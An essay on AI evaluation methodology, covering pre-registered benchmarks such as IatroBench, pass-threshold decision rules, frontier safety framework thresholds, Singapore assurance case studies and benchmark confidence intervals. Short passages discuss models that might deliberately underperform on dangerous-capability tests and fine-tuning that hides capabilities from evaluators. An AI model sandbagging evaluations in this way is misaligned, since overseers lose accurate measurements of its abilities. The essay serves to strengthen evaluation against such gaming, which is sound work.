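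Hofman and colleagues tested how well researchers understand this. They asked six doctoral students to use the two-part form while building a model to predict depression from a survey of American teenagers. The students could choose among 12 outcome variables and 24 predictors. Several had to be reminded to commit to one approach before training. One registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean, later decided the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean because of the form. Afterwards the interviewers asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Three would have stood by the result, and three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the estimate if they didn't fully report it. The sample was six students from one university answering a hypothetical question, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. But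 the three who would have gone back to the test data had just used a form designed to prevent that, and filling it in evidently hadn't taught them its purpose.

Cryptographic hashes are easy to confuse with registration because researchers often use the two together. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string, and no one has a practical way to make another file with the same string. A researcher can therefore publish the string now and the plan later, and readers can confirm that the plan has not changed.

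*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) is a typical case. Its plan was completed on 1 October 2026, Hong Kong time, a few hours late because of an outage. The published material includes the plan, its hash and a log of deviations. For example, the study used 287 requests instead of the planned 300 and computed its intervals without the planned grouping by task type. With the grouping restored, all ten main contrasts stayed above zero. Reporting a deviation this way is useful because readers learn what changed and whether it mattered.

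The hash shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. It doesn't show whether someone had already run the experiment, and it establishes the date only if an independent party recorded it. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the plan as a dated entry in a code repository, which is convenient, but the date comes from the researcher's own computer. The plan in the audit by Lu, Zhu and Li has this weakness. OSF and AsPredicted supply the date themselves.

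### IatroBench: a registered benchmark and its deviations

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is the most instructive registered benchmark so far, because Gringras published a line-by-line comparison of his plan with what he did. It tested whether language models withhold medical information that a patient needs. Its 60 clinical scenarios include 22 matched pairs. In one scenario of each pair a patient asks for help, and in the other a doctor asks about a patient in much the same situation. Six models answered every scenario ten times, giving 3,600 responses. Graders scored each response from 0 to 4 for "omission harm", the harm done by leaving out what the person needed.

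Gringras registered eight hypotheses on OSF before collecting data for the main run. The planned main outcome was a detailed, structured evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6, following a protocol he wrote. Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses by a simpler procedure for comparison. The table shows the most important differences between the plan and the study.

| Plan | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
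| Structured scores for every main-run response, and no pilot data | 785 structured scores, 540 of them from a pilot | Only 245 of the 3,600 main-run responses, or 6.8%, have a structured score |
| Hypothesis 1: average the scores by scenario and leave out empty responses | Each response counted separately, with empty ones scored 4 | Six of six models pass, where the planned analysis gives five |
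| Hypothesis 2: a separate test for each model | The planned tests, plus a pooled test | Three of five models significant after correction; the added pooled test gives p = 0.003 |
| Hypothesis 4: a permutation test | A description of the patterns | No test result |
| Compare the structured scores with physicians' scores, and revise the grading prompt if agreement is too low | Not run | The main outcome measure lacks its planned check |

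The test of the first hypothesis, that every model causes more than a minimal amount of omission harm, shows how much one exclusion rule can matter. Of the 125 structured scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 18 were for responses with no text, which Gringras had decided in advance to exclude. Without them, the model's average harm is 0.64, and the planned test gives p = 0.08. If they are included and scored as the worst possible harm, the average is 1.13 and the result is highly significant. Including them is reasonable because a blank answer helps nobody, but nearly all of GPT-5.2's blank responses in the main run had used the full limit of 2,048 tokens, so they may reflect the configuration more than any reluctance to help. Without the registration, a reader would have had no reason to ask which rule was chosen first.

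The missing check is more serious, because the structured evaluation was the main measure for all eight hypotheses. Two physicians graded 100 responses, but they used the simpler grader's rubric, and only seven of those responses also had a structured score. For those seven, the average harm score was 1.43 in the structured evaluation, compared with 0.14 and 0.00 from the two physicians. The check was meant to investigate gaps like this, though seven responses are too few to support a conclusion and the rubrics differ. The plan called for revision if agreement, measured by kappa, fell below 0.60. That threshold may have been too demanding, since the two physicians' agreement with each other reached only 0.578 on weighted kappa.

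Because Gringras registered his hypotheses in advance, readers can also see two that he reports as unsupported. He predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between what they tell doctors and what they tell patients. The correlation was 0.10, and with five models it would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. He also predicted a difference between advice that conflicts with safety training and advice that does not. The models gave 72.1% of the first kind and 69.8% of the second, which is no clear difference.

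His abstract nevertheless features a related comparison that is not among the registered tests he lists. Models did 13.1 percentage points worse for patients than for doctors on the conflicting advice, and there was no clear gap on other advice. The evidence that the gap is confined to conflicting advice also weakens when he treats the scenario pair as the unit of analysis (p = 0.07 over the eight pairs involved). The finding is plausible but needs its own registered test.

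A registration can be ambiguous even when its author follows it, if it sets two criteria for the same hypothesis. For scenarios where caution is the right answer, Gringras registered a target, average omission harm of at most 1, and a decision rule, an upper confidence bound of at most 1.5. The average was 1.15, which missed the target, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 1.37, which satisfied the rule. He counts the hypothesis as supported and reports both outcomes.

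IatroBench's central finding doesn't depend on the partial scoring alone. The average gap between patients and doctors was 0.22 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36) under the simpler grader and 0.38 under the structured evaluation, though most of the 0.22-point gap came from one model, Llama 4. The study departed from its registered plan, but readers could use the registration to see which conclusions changed as a result.

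### A prompt search with sealed test items

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, kept much closer to their plans, and their record shows the drawbacks of strict adherence. They studied programs that search for better prompts by proposing a change, scoring it and keeping it if the score rises. An earlier such search had seemed to correct the poor performance of a small model tuned on the biology of ageing, and the gain had held up on fresh items. Later audits found that the starting configuration had produced no readable answers and that the software had been sending the model the correct answer to each item. Testing on fresh items had not exposed this because the software sent the model those answers too.

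Xu and Chen ran four registered studies. They divided the items into groups for searching, replication and final testing, and froze each plan before running any model on the replication or test items. In the first three studies, they also locked the prompts selected in the search before making the first test call. They kept the sealed items themselves, so readers have to rely on their logs to check that the items stayed sealed. The logs are detailed, though, and Xu and Chen report all 65 primary results from the first two studies, favourable or not.

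The third study required a benchmark to have at least 1,000 test items to qualify for a confirmatory test. Autocast, a set of yes-or-no forecasting questions, had 977, so Xu and Chen decided from the counts alone, before any model call, to treat it as exploratory, and they gave it no verdict. The searched prompts raised accuracy on Autocast by 6.9 to 19.1 percentage points, but the final accuracy was within 0.7 points of what a program would score by always answering "no". On a financial news benchmark that did qualify, the searched prompts beat a program that always gives the same answer by about 16 to 20 points, and this result is confirmatory.

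Even these plans left room for interpretation. In the first study, one rule gave a general criterion and then listed two cases that did not cover every possibility, and the choice of reading changed one verdict from inconclusive to failed. In the third, the analysis code raised a warning flag for 4 of 16 searches, while the definition in the written plan applied to none. Neither discrepancy affected a main conclusion, but a registration that includes both prose and code should state which one takes precedence.

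The fourth study, registered on OSF on 3 November 2026, ended with no confirmatory results. The plan required Xu and Chen to compute a fingerprint of every request and log the lists before the first replication call. Instead, they saved each request and its fingerprint shortly before sending it, so they had committed none of the lists to their repository when the replication calls began. They disclosed this at the time but did not class it as a deviation. After they had read the results, the coding agent Codex pointed out in a review that it was a deviation under their own rules, and that any deviation made every result descriptive. Xu and Chen accepted this and withdrew the labels from the five claims, out of 12, that had met their criteria. None of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis changed.

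This was honest, and they lost something by it, but the rule was a poor one. A late fingerprint and a changed metric do very different damage, and treating them equally gives researchers a reason to argue about what counts as a deviation. A better plan would state in advance which departures cancel a confirmatory claim and which require only a note and a reanalysis, of the kind that *Answering in the User's Variety* supplied for its intervals.

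The four studies also show that registration, which guards against choosing among results, does not help when a fault affects every run. Xu and Chen added known faults to an evaluation, such as the leaked answers, and tested whether a replication using the same software would reproduce the distorted score. It did in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, though in 7 of those 9 the design largely guaranteed the outcome. Finding such a fault requires inspecting the inputs and comparing the score with trivial baselines.

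### Objections and replies

Vaccaro sets out six objections to pre-registration and answers each. The answers are not equally good.

A registered plan can commit to an estimate with its interval, a prediction error or a cost threshold just as well as to a significance test. So researchers who dislike registration because they associate it with significance tests are mistaken. Xu and Chen registered verdicts that depend on whether a whole interval lies within five percentage points of a baseline, which conveys more than a p-value does.

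Another worry is that registration stifles discovery, since many interesting model behaviours turn up by accident. Vaccaro replies that researchers remain free to explore as long as they label what they find as exploratory. One of Hofman and colleagues' students first objected that the form would have blocked an earlier discovery about transformer networks, then realized, unprompted, that the work had been exploratory and the form did not apply to it. Vaccaro's reply is sound in principle, but in practice it depends on reviewers and readers valuing exploratory work, because otherwise researchers have a reason to mislabel it.

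Vaccaro concedes more to the objection that any single specification is arbitrary. A result obtained with one registered prompt may not hold for another. The remedy is to register a set of prompts, models and settings, together with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. This improves the evidence, but someone still has to choose the set, and that choice can also be arbitrary. It also requires many more runs, which is feasible for thousands of short questions but difficult for coding tasks that take hours each.

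An evaluation needs both pre-registration and open code with full records. Supporters of open code argue that machine learning already has a better safeguard than pre-registration, because anyone can rerun a published experiment. Vaccaro correctly answers that a rerun repeats only the published set of choices and doesn't reveal the alternatives, which reviewers rarely have the time or money to search for. But open code and full records catch errors that pre-registration would not. Earlier versions of Gringras's paper, for example, compared the two graders using scores from different sets of responses, a mistake that other people can catch if they have the records. Gringras did not keep the individual records for the 245 main-run responses with structured scores, so nobody can recompute any result that used more than those responses' omission scores.

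The remaining two objections are harder to answer, and both concern the low cost of experiments. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that registration makes sense when experiments are expensive, but when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make it easier to search for a flattering result, which increases the need for a commitment. She notes that researchers also endorse registering reviews of existing studies, even though reanalysing published work costs almost nothing. Her argument shows that cheap experiments need some restraint, but not that registration provides it, because the same low cost lets a researcher try fifty prompts in an afternoon and then register the best one.

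Vaccaro addresses registration after peeking by requiring the pilot history and a signed statement that data collection has not begun. This works well for honest researchers, because someone who tried fifteen prompts has to record that, and readers can discount the result accordingly. It also makes cheating riskier, since a dishonest researcher has to lie in writing and might be contradicted by server logs or colleagues. But Vaccaro acknowledges that people can lie, and a file, hash or time stamp would not reveal it.

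Pre-registration depends less on honesty when the registered test is one that nobody could have run yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that took this approach. The first stage tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on two tasks under 11 configurations each. The plan, filed with AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, then committed the study to testing models that those companies had not yet released. Eligible models had to be mid-tier conversational models listed on OpenRouter, a public service, and small and special-purpose versions were excluded. The first eligible model to appear, Grok 4.20, was used for the confirmatory test, and five later models were used to check whether the result persisted.

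An evaluator who pre-registers an evaluation before a model is released can't learn that model's answers by testing older ones, although a new model often resembles its predecessors closely enough for a good guess. Someone with early access to the model could still cheat, which matters if the evaluator works for the company that makes it. The method also requires waiting for a release, and it can't assess a model that is already on the market. To evaluate a released model, an evaluator can instead commit to items that do not exist yet, such as the problems in next month's programming contests.

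## Pass thresholds and the rules for deciding a pass

A pre-registered plan that sets a pass threshold also needs a decision rule, which states in full how the evaluator turns a score and its uncertainty into a verdict. For example, if the threshold is 80% and a model answers 164 of 200 items correctly (82%), whether it passes depends on that rule.

### Three rules for an 80% mark

Under a point-estimate rule, the model passes if its score reaches 80%, so 164 correct answers are enough. The rule is easy to apply but does not account for chance. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% would pass slightly more than half the time, and a slightly worse model would pass almost as often.

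Under a lower-bound rule, the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach 80%. Only one kind of error matters for this rule, since nobody minds if the model is better than it looks. The evaluator can therefore use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side and replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 1.645:

lower bound = 0.82 − 1.645 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.775

The model fails because its lower bound is 77.5%. The lower end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval would be 76.7%, so the plan has to specify which kind of bound to use.

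To rule out a capability, an evaluator can use an upper-bound rule, concluding that the model's accuracy is below 80% only if the upper bound is below 80%. With 164 correct answers, the upper bound is 86.5%, so the evaluator can neither conclude that the model reaches 80% nor rule it out.

| Correct out of 200 | Score | One-sided 95% bounds | Point-estimate rule | What the bounds support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
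| 149 | 74.5% | 69.4% and 79.6% | Fail | Below 80% |
| 155 | 77.5% | 72.6% and 82.4% | Fail | Inconclusive |
| 164 | 82.0% | 77.5% and 86.5% | Pass | Inconclusive |
| 169 | 84.5% | 80.3% and 88.7% | Pass | Above 80% |

Every result from 150 to 168 correct answers is inconclusive, and the point-estimate rule gives a firm verdict on all of them. (An exact binomial calculation, which avoids the approximation in the formula, raises the upper cutoff from 169 to 170.)

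### Retries and sample size

The point-estimate rule is especially easy to exploit by retrying. A model with a true accuracy of 78% ought to fail, but its exact binomial chance of getting at least 160 of 200 fresh items right is about 28%. If the developer can draw another 200 items after each failure without reporting it, the model has about an 80% chance of passing at least once in five tries, and readers couldn't tell from the published result how many tries it took.

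Retries are much less likely to produce a pass under the lower-bound rule. The same model passes about 1.4% of the time on one try and about 7% of the time within five. Retrying on the same 200 items also helps the developer less than retrying on new ones, because the choice of items no longer varies. If the developer discloses the number of tries, the evaluator can apply the Bonferroni correction and test each of five tries at the 1% level.

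A strict rule also fails good models when the test is small. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would reach 169 correct answers out of 200 only about 62% of the time. To find how many items would give it an 80% chance, the evaluator needs a cutoff that is 1.645 standard errors above 80%, to limit false passes, and 0.842 standard errors below 85%, to limit false failures. Those two distances have to fit into the five-point gap:

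√n = (1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05 ≈ 19.2

Squaring gives about 370 items. The number depends heavily on how far the model's true accuracy is above the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 90% needs only about 83 items, while one at 82% needs about 2,400. GPQA-Diamond has 198 items, so it is too small to certify a model that is a few points above a threshold, whatever the threshold is.

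### When failures are rare

For some tests the evaluator hopes to see no failures, but the usual standard error formula gives zero in that case, so it can't be used to bound the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the bound is almost exactly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

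The company impress.ai, for example, had its hiring product, part of which interviews job candidates by chat without human supervision, tested in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. This programme pairs firms using generative AI with outside testers. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, the testing firm Asenion attacked the system with hostile prompts in each risk category. If an attack succeeded, Asenion stopped and rated the category as high risk. If none did, it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 1%, which takes about 300 unsuccessful attacks per category by the rule of three.

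Stopping early does no harm under this rule, because an early stop can only produce a failure. But the rule is strict: a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 300 attacks without a failure only 22% of the time. The one-page summary of the same case also mentions a different target, a margin of error of ±2 percentage points, but doesn't make clear which scores it applies to. For a rate near 50%, that margin would take about 2,400 tests.

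The 1% bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the threshold applies to one attempt or to a persistent attacker. The same problem arises in the foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025), which reports 380 machine-written prompts and 1,112 queries. The failure rate will be higher if a prompt counts as a failure when any of its repeats fails than if each query counts separately.

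### Non-inferiority and the inconclusive verdict

Evaluators often want to know whether a cheaper or safer version of a model is still good enough. They can check this with a non-inferiority test, in which they first choose a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The new version passes if the lower bound on the difference, new minus old, stays above minus that margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough for a pass, since the test may have had too little power.

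Here are four possible results for a compressed model, with a margin of three percentage points.

| Observed difference | Standard error | One-sided 95% bounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.0 | −2.4 and +0.8 | Non-inferior |
| −0.8 | 2.0 | −4.1 and +2.5 | Inconclusive |
| −2.0 | 0.5 | −2.8 and −1.2 | Non-inferior, though measurably worse |
| −6.0 | 1.0 | −7.6 and −4.4 | Inferior |

The compressed model can be significantly worse and still pass, which is the intended result if a loss of two points doesn't matter. But if the margin allows each new version to score up to three points below the previous one, five updates could lower the score by almost 15 points without a failed test. Comparing every version with one fixed reference prevents this.

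The plan should include a rule for inconclusive results, because someone still has to decide what to do with the model. The evaluator might collect a fixed number of extra items and use a stricter significance level to account for testing twice, or might fall back on a default such as keeping the old model. Without such a rule, a developer in a hurry tends to treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

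### Where the number comes from

An evaluator can sometimes calculate a pass threshold from the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one. Suppose each right answer from an assistant saves 10 minutes and each wrong one takes 40 minutes to repair. At accuracy p, the gains and losses balance when 10p = 40(1 − p), which gives p = 0.80. Below 80% accuracy, using the assistant loses time on average. If repairs took only 10 minutes, the threshold would be 50%.

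How sure the evaluator needs to be depends on how much worse it is to wrongly approve a model than to wrongly reject it. If wrong approval is 19 times as bad, the evaluator should approve only when the probability that the model is below the mark is less than 1 in 20, which gives a reason for the usual 5%. Strictly, a confidence bound does not give this probability, which also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. With a large test and no strong prior belief, the bound is a close enough approximation for this purpose.

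The relative harm of missed cases and false alarms can also differ within one product. *Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System for Chest X-ray*, by the testing company Resaro, compared an AI system with human radiologists and studied several operating thresholds. A low threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and missing an emergency is far more harmful than taking a second look at a healthy lung. The study helped clinicians choose different balances for different levels of triage.

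Human performance is a common source of thresholds because readers understand it, but "human level" depends on which humans are tested. The funder Open Philanthropy, in its 2025 call for research proposals on AI evaluation, noted that OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs who scored 69.7% on GPQA-Diamond. That baseline is an estimate, and its standard error would be about 3.3 points if each of the 198 items had contributed one independent answer. A model at 72% would then not clearly have beaten the experts. For dangerous capabilities, Open Philanthropy wants baselines from novices as well as professionals. A model that only matches a professional gives a professional attacker little extra help but could help a novice a great deal.

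A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and which step the AI model would make easier. A threshold derived from a threat model has a meaning outside the benchmark. For example, an evaluator might argue that anyone who can complete a certain set of hacking tasks could also break into a poorly defended hospital network. The threshold is only as good as that argument, but a security expert can at least dispute the argument.

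### Opposite burdens of proof

A company that advertises a model's ability should have to show that the lower bound on the model's score is above the pass threshold. If a company instead calls a model safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, the upper bound should have to be below the threshold. An inconclusive result proves neither claim, so the company should not advertise the ability in the first case and should keep its precautions in the second.

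The burden of proof also changes what the tester gains from a small test. Suppose the danger mark is 20% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that solves 30 of 200 scores 15%, with an upper bound of 19.2%, so the test rules out the dangerous level. A model that solves 7 of 50 scores only 14%, but its upper bound is 22.1%, so the test can't rule out that level. If the rule instead treated a model as safe until its lower bound passed 20%, a developer could improve the chances of a safe verdict by running fewer tasks.

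Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed them, but applied them because it could no longer rule out the need.

Even a narrow interval doesn't prove that an ability is absent, because the test may not have brought out what the model can do. The harness alone made a difference of about 80 points to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at low reasoning effort, and a dangerous-capability test run in a weak harness could miss just as much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions that a developer needs before a low score can count as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have

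- considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm,
- chosen test tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could do the dangerous thing, and
- drawn out the model's full ability.

A model could fail a test and still be dangerous if the test requires it to write an attack program from scratch but a real attacker could succeed by modifying an existing one. A model may also pass simple component tasks without being able to combine them, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that it is dangerous. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for harder tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

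Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers list and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think the assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, whose abilities evaluators can study. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for models that act on their own, because such a model might find routes to harm that nobody thought of or might deliberately do badly on the test. If regulators adopted this proposal as written, it would probably halt the development of high-risk systems now. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept the milder requirement that developers state the assumptions behind a safety claim.

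### Thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

In frontier safety frameworks, AI developers commit to particular precautions if a model becomes dangerous enough. Barnett and Thiergart describe the procedure behind the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024. The developer identifies a threat, designs test tasks to stand in for it, tries to get the model to do them, and takes some action, such as withholding release, if the model succeeds. For future models, the developer tests for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one.

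Those early frameworks defined dangerous capabilities mainly in words, for example by whether a model could substantially help someone make a weapon. A developer can use such a definition as a decision rule only after specifying the tests, the threshold score and how to treat uncertainty. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of open research questions still included how to set clear, measurable thresholds for the minimum capability that would enable serious harm. So a developer could commit publicly to a threshold and still have discretion to decide, after seeing the scores, whether the model had crossed it.

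The precursor approach needs a margin as well as a threshold. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish red lines, where development must stop, from yellow lines, where it may continue only with great caution. A yellow line helps only if the developer tests often enough to catch a model between the two lines, and nobody knows how to predict the size of that gap. Open Philanthropy illustrates how fast scores can move with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Leading models scored under 2% when the benchmark came out, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached 25%. A yellow line at 10% would have given no warning between those two results.

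A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, is the natural place to show that the developer set the pass threshold before seeing the results. For each dangerous-capability test, the card would need to give the threshold, the date it was set, and the kind of bound used. If the developer changed the threshold after seeing results, the card should also say whether the model passed under the old one.

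### Singapore's case studies

Singapore's AI assurance sandbox provides some evidence of how often evaluators publish a decision rule. The AI Verify Foundation and a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched it as a pilot in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) lists what participants are expected to make public, including "Interpretation/thresholds", described as the calibration used to tell good results from bad. The test results stay confidential.

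A project on the funding site Manifund read 29 of the published case studies and reported that a reader could recover the decision rule in only three. A low count helps the project's case for funding, because it is asking for up to $25,000 to develop software that locks a pass threshold before a test. It publishes its method and its finding for each document, so others can check them.

The total is slightly off or out of date, since the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 30 case studies, 17 from 2025 and 13 from 2026. One more document would barely change the proportion. Six of the case studies are also consistent with the project's low count. Two give at least one usable rule, and four give no overall pass mark.

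The impress.ai case is one of the two. It counts any successful attack as a failure and sets a 1% bound. The project also states that only one case gives an explicit numeric threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the impress.ai bound. The project may regard the 1% figure as a rule for how long to test, but that figure and the ban on successful attacks together determine whether a system passes.

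The other is the foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025), on software that scores answers to interview questions. The tester required an impact ratio (the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group) of at least 80%. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal hiring guidelines. The project first wrote that New York City's Local Law 144 required the threshold, but later corrected this because the law requires an audit and its publication without setting a threshold. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the required audit as a study of disparate impact by race and gender.

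Even this explicit threshold is an incomplete decision rule, because the case study does not mention a confidence bound. Suppose an employer selects 25 of 50 applicants from one group and 20 of 50 from another. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, which just passes, but would fail with one fewer selection from the second group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.24, so the data are consistent with both severe discrimination against the second group and a modest advantage for it.

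The rule also has to name the unit it applies to. If one job's selection rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and another job's are the reverse, each job has an impact ratio of 0.67. Pooling the two jobs gives a ratio of 1.0 if the numbers of applicants are equal. Fortune (2026) reports that a Stanford study of a hiring algorithm found this kind of masking in practice. Nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants, 25.87% of that group's total, went to positions where the outcome fell below the federal threshold, but grouping positions by occupation hid this.

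The same interview-scoring case has two weaker rules. The first requires good answers to score above the mean of all responses and bad answers below it, so a scoring system could pass by giving good answers 51 points and bad ones 49. The second requires the average deviation from another model's scores to stay within an acceptable range, but the case study gives no figure for it.

In the four remaining cases, the lack of a pass mark has different consequences. In the foundation's *AGILTrust*, on software that analyses news for misinformation, the tester defined exactly when a test case fails and compared two safety filters by the share of cases that passed. Such a comparison doesn't need a pass mark, but it does need a rule for how large a difference must be to count. It also needs a rule for scoring empty answers, which the system sometimes gave. If an empty answer counts as safe because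 it triggers no risk, the filter that blocks the most will look best.

In the foundation's *UltraScale No-code AI-powered RAG Platform* (2025), the tester flagged translations that fell below "predefined confidence thresholds" for inspection. The case study doesn't give the thresholds, and the tester used them only to choose what people would check, not to decide whether the system passed. The fact-checking case study reports the numbers of test prompts but no tolerable error rate.

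A pass mark would have helped least in the foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring* (2025), where the tester measured whether a drafting tool's text was faithful to the clinical trial data. The tester had no direct access to the original inputs, so reconstructed them from the finished report. An error repeated throughout the report could therefore have ended up in the reference data too, and even a score of 100% would not have ruled it out.

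The case studies are good evidence that readers rarely see the decision rule, even in a programme that asks for it, but much weaker evidence that the testers had no rule. The impress.ai summary mentions predefined acceptance thresholds for overall pass rates but doesn't give them, and an assurance firm told the Manifund project that its assessment plans already set the criteria before testing. The project calls this the best objection it has received. Confidential plans may well keep testers to their criteria, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

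### Arbitrary, outdated and easy to game

As critics of thresholds point out, a model at 79.9% is no worse in any practical sense than one at 80.1%, so a threshold is defensible only as a way to make a decision that has to be yes or no. One alternative is a graded scale. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes an index with five levels instead of pass or fail. Grades give buyers more information, but a five-level scale has four boundaries with the same problem, and a buyer still has to choose the lowest acceptable level. Publishing the score and its interval next to the verdict is more useful, because readers can then apply their own thresholds, depending on how much errors matter to them. Leaving out the threshold doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because someone will still decide whether 79.9% is good enough, and will do so knowing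 which model got it.

Thresholds also go out of date. A threshold such as "better than the best existing model" goes out of date with every release. A break-even threshold, like the 80% for the time-saving assistant, stays valid until the costs change, however good other models become. A threshold tied to harm depends on attackers and defences, so it might need to change if hospitals improved their security. The test itself often goes out of date soonest, once its items are too easy to separate an adequate model from a dangerous one. Setting an expiry date for the threshold deals with most of these problems, provided that the evaluator revises it between tests and not between a result and the decision.

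The Manifund project has had to revise one of its own thresholds. It had promised to stop seeking money unless an outside software framework adopted its format by 1 December 2026. By late August it had moved the date to 1 February 2027 and added two other ways to succeed. An organisation could make the format a condition for accepting an evaluation, or a customer could pay to use it. The project announced the changes on its page before either deadline, as it should have. But all of them make success easier, so a reader in February should also check whether the project met the original test.

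The last objection is that developers will tune their models to any pass mark they know. A developer that knows only that the mark is 80% on next month's items can respond only by making the model better at that kind of task, whereas one that has the items can train on them. Publishing the rule but keeping the items secret therefore preserves most of the benefits of both publication and secrecy.

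On tests for dangerous capabilities, developers benefit from low scores instead of high ones. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to test how easily fine-tuning could lower a model's result on a particular test without detection. Sealed test items offer less protection against this, since a developer could suppress a whole type of answer without seeing the items, or put little effort into the prompts and tools. A threshold for a safety test therefore needs a minimum standard of effort, such as a required harness, a number of attempts per task and a budget for each, and someone other than the developer should check that the evaluators met it.

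## What a confidence interval on a benchmark score covers

The bounds in a decision rule depend on which quantity the evaluator wants to bound. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines two quantities that are easy to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the benchmark's fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of items that the benchmark represents.

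Suppose a bank tests a model on the 200 enquiries that make up nearly all of its customer traffic. The bank cares about those 200 enquiries, so it needs benchmark accuracy. A university that uses 200 physics problems to judge whether a model can do physics cares mostly about problems outside the test, so it needs generalized accuracy.

The average score estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The interval for benchmark accuracy treats the items as fixed, so it covers only the variation in the model's answers when the test is repeated. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for a different set of problems. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, where some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

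### Items and trials

Much of the current practice of putting error bars on benchmark scores comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). At the time, developers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. Miller treated benchmark items as random draws from an unseen population and applied statistical formulas already used in other sciences.

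Let x be the model's probability of getting a particular item right. It varies from item to item, and its variance across the population is the between-item variance, B. On a single item, the outcome of one trial also varies, with variance x(1 − x). The average of this over all items is the within-item variance, W. If the evaluator runs K independent trials on an item and averages them, the within-item part shrinks to W/K, while the luck of having drawn an easy or a hard item remains. The two parts are independent, so they add, and averaging over n items divides the total by n:

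variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

The standard error for generalized accuracy is the square root of this variance. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so B drops out and the variance is W/(nK).

In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 200 items, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows.

| Trials per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
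|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 0 |

More trials can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but they soon stop helping with generalized accuracy, whose standard error cannot fall below 2.0 points with 200 items. The evaluator could reach 2.5 points with four trials on each of 200 items, or with one trial on each of 400, which takes half as many trials. If new items took no effort to write, adding them would always be the better use of a fixed number of trials. In practice, an expert may need hours to write one, in which case running a few extra trials on existing items takes less effort. Miller recommends raising K, the number of trials per item, until W/K is small compared with B, where W is the variance within items and B is the variance between them.

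Repeated trials help less when a model answers each item more consistently. For example, two models might both score 70% on 200 items. One always gets the same 140 items right and the other 60 wrong, so W is zero and its standard error for generalized accuracy stays at 3.2 points however often the evaluator repeats the test. The other model has a 70% chance of answering each item correctly, so B is zero and running four trials per item halves its standard error to 1.6 points, the same as running one trial on each of 800 items.

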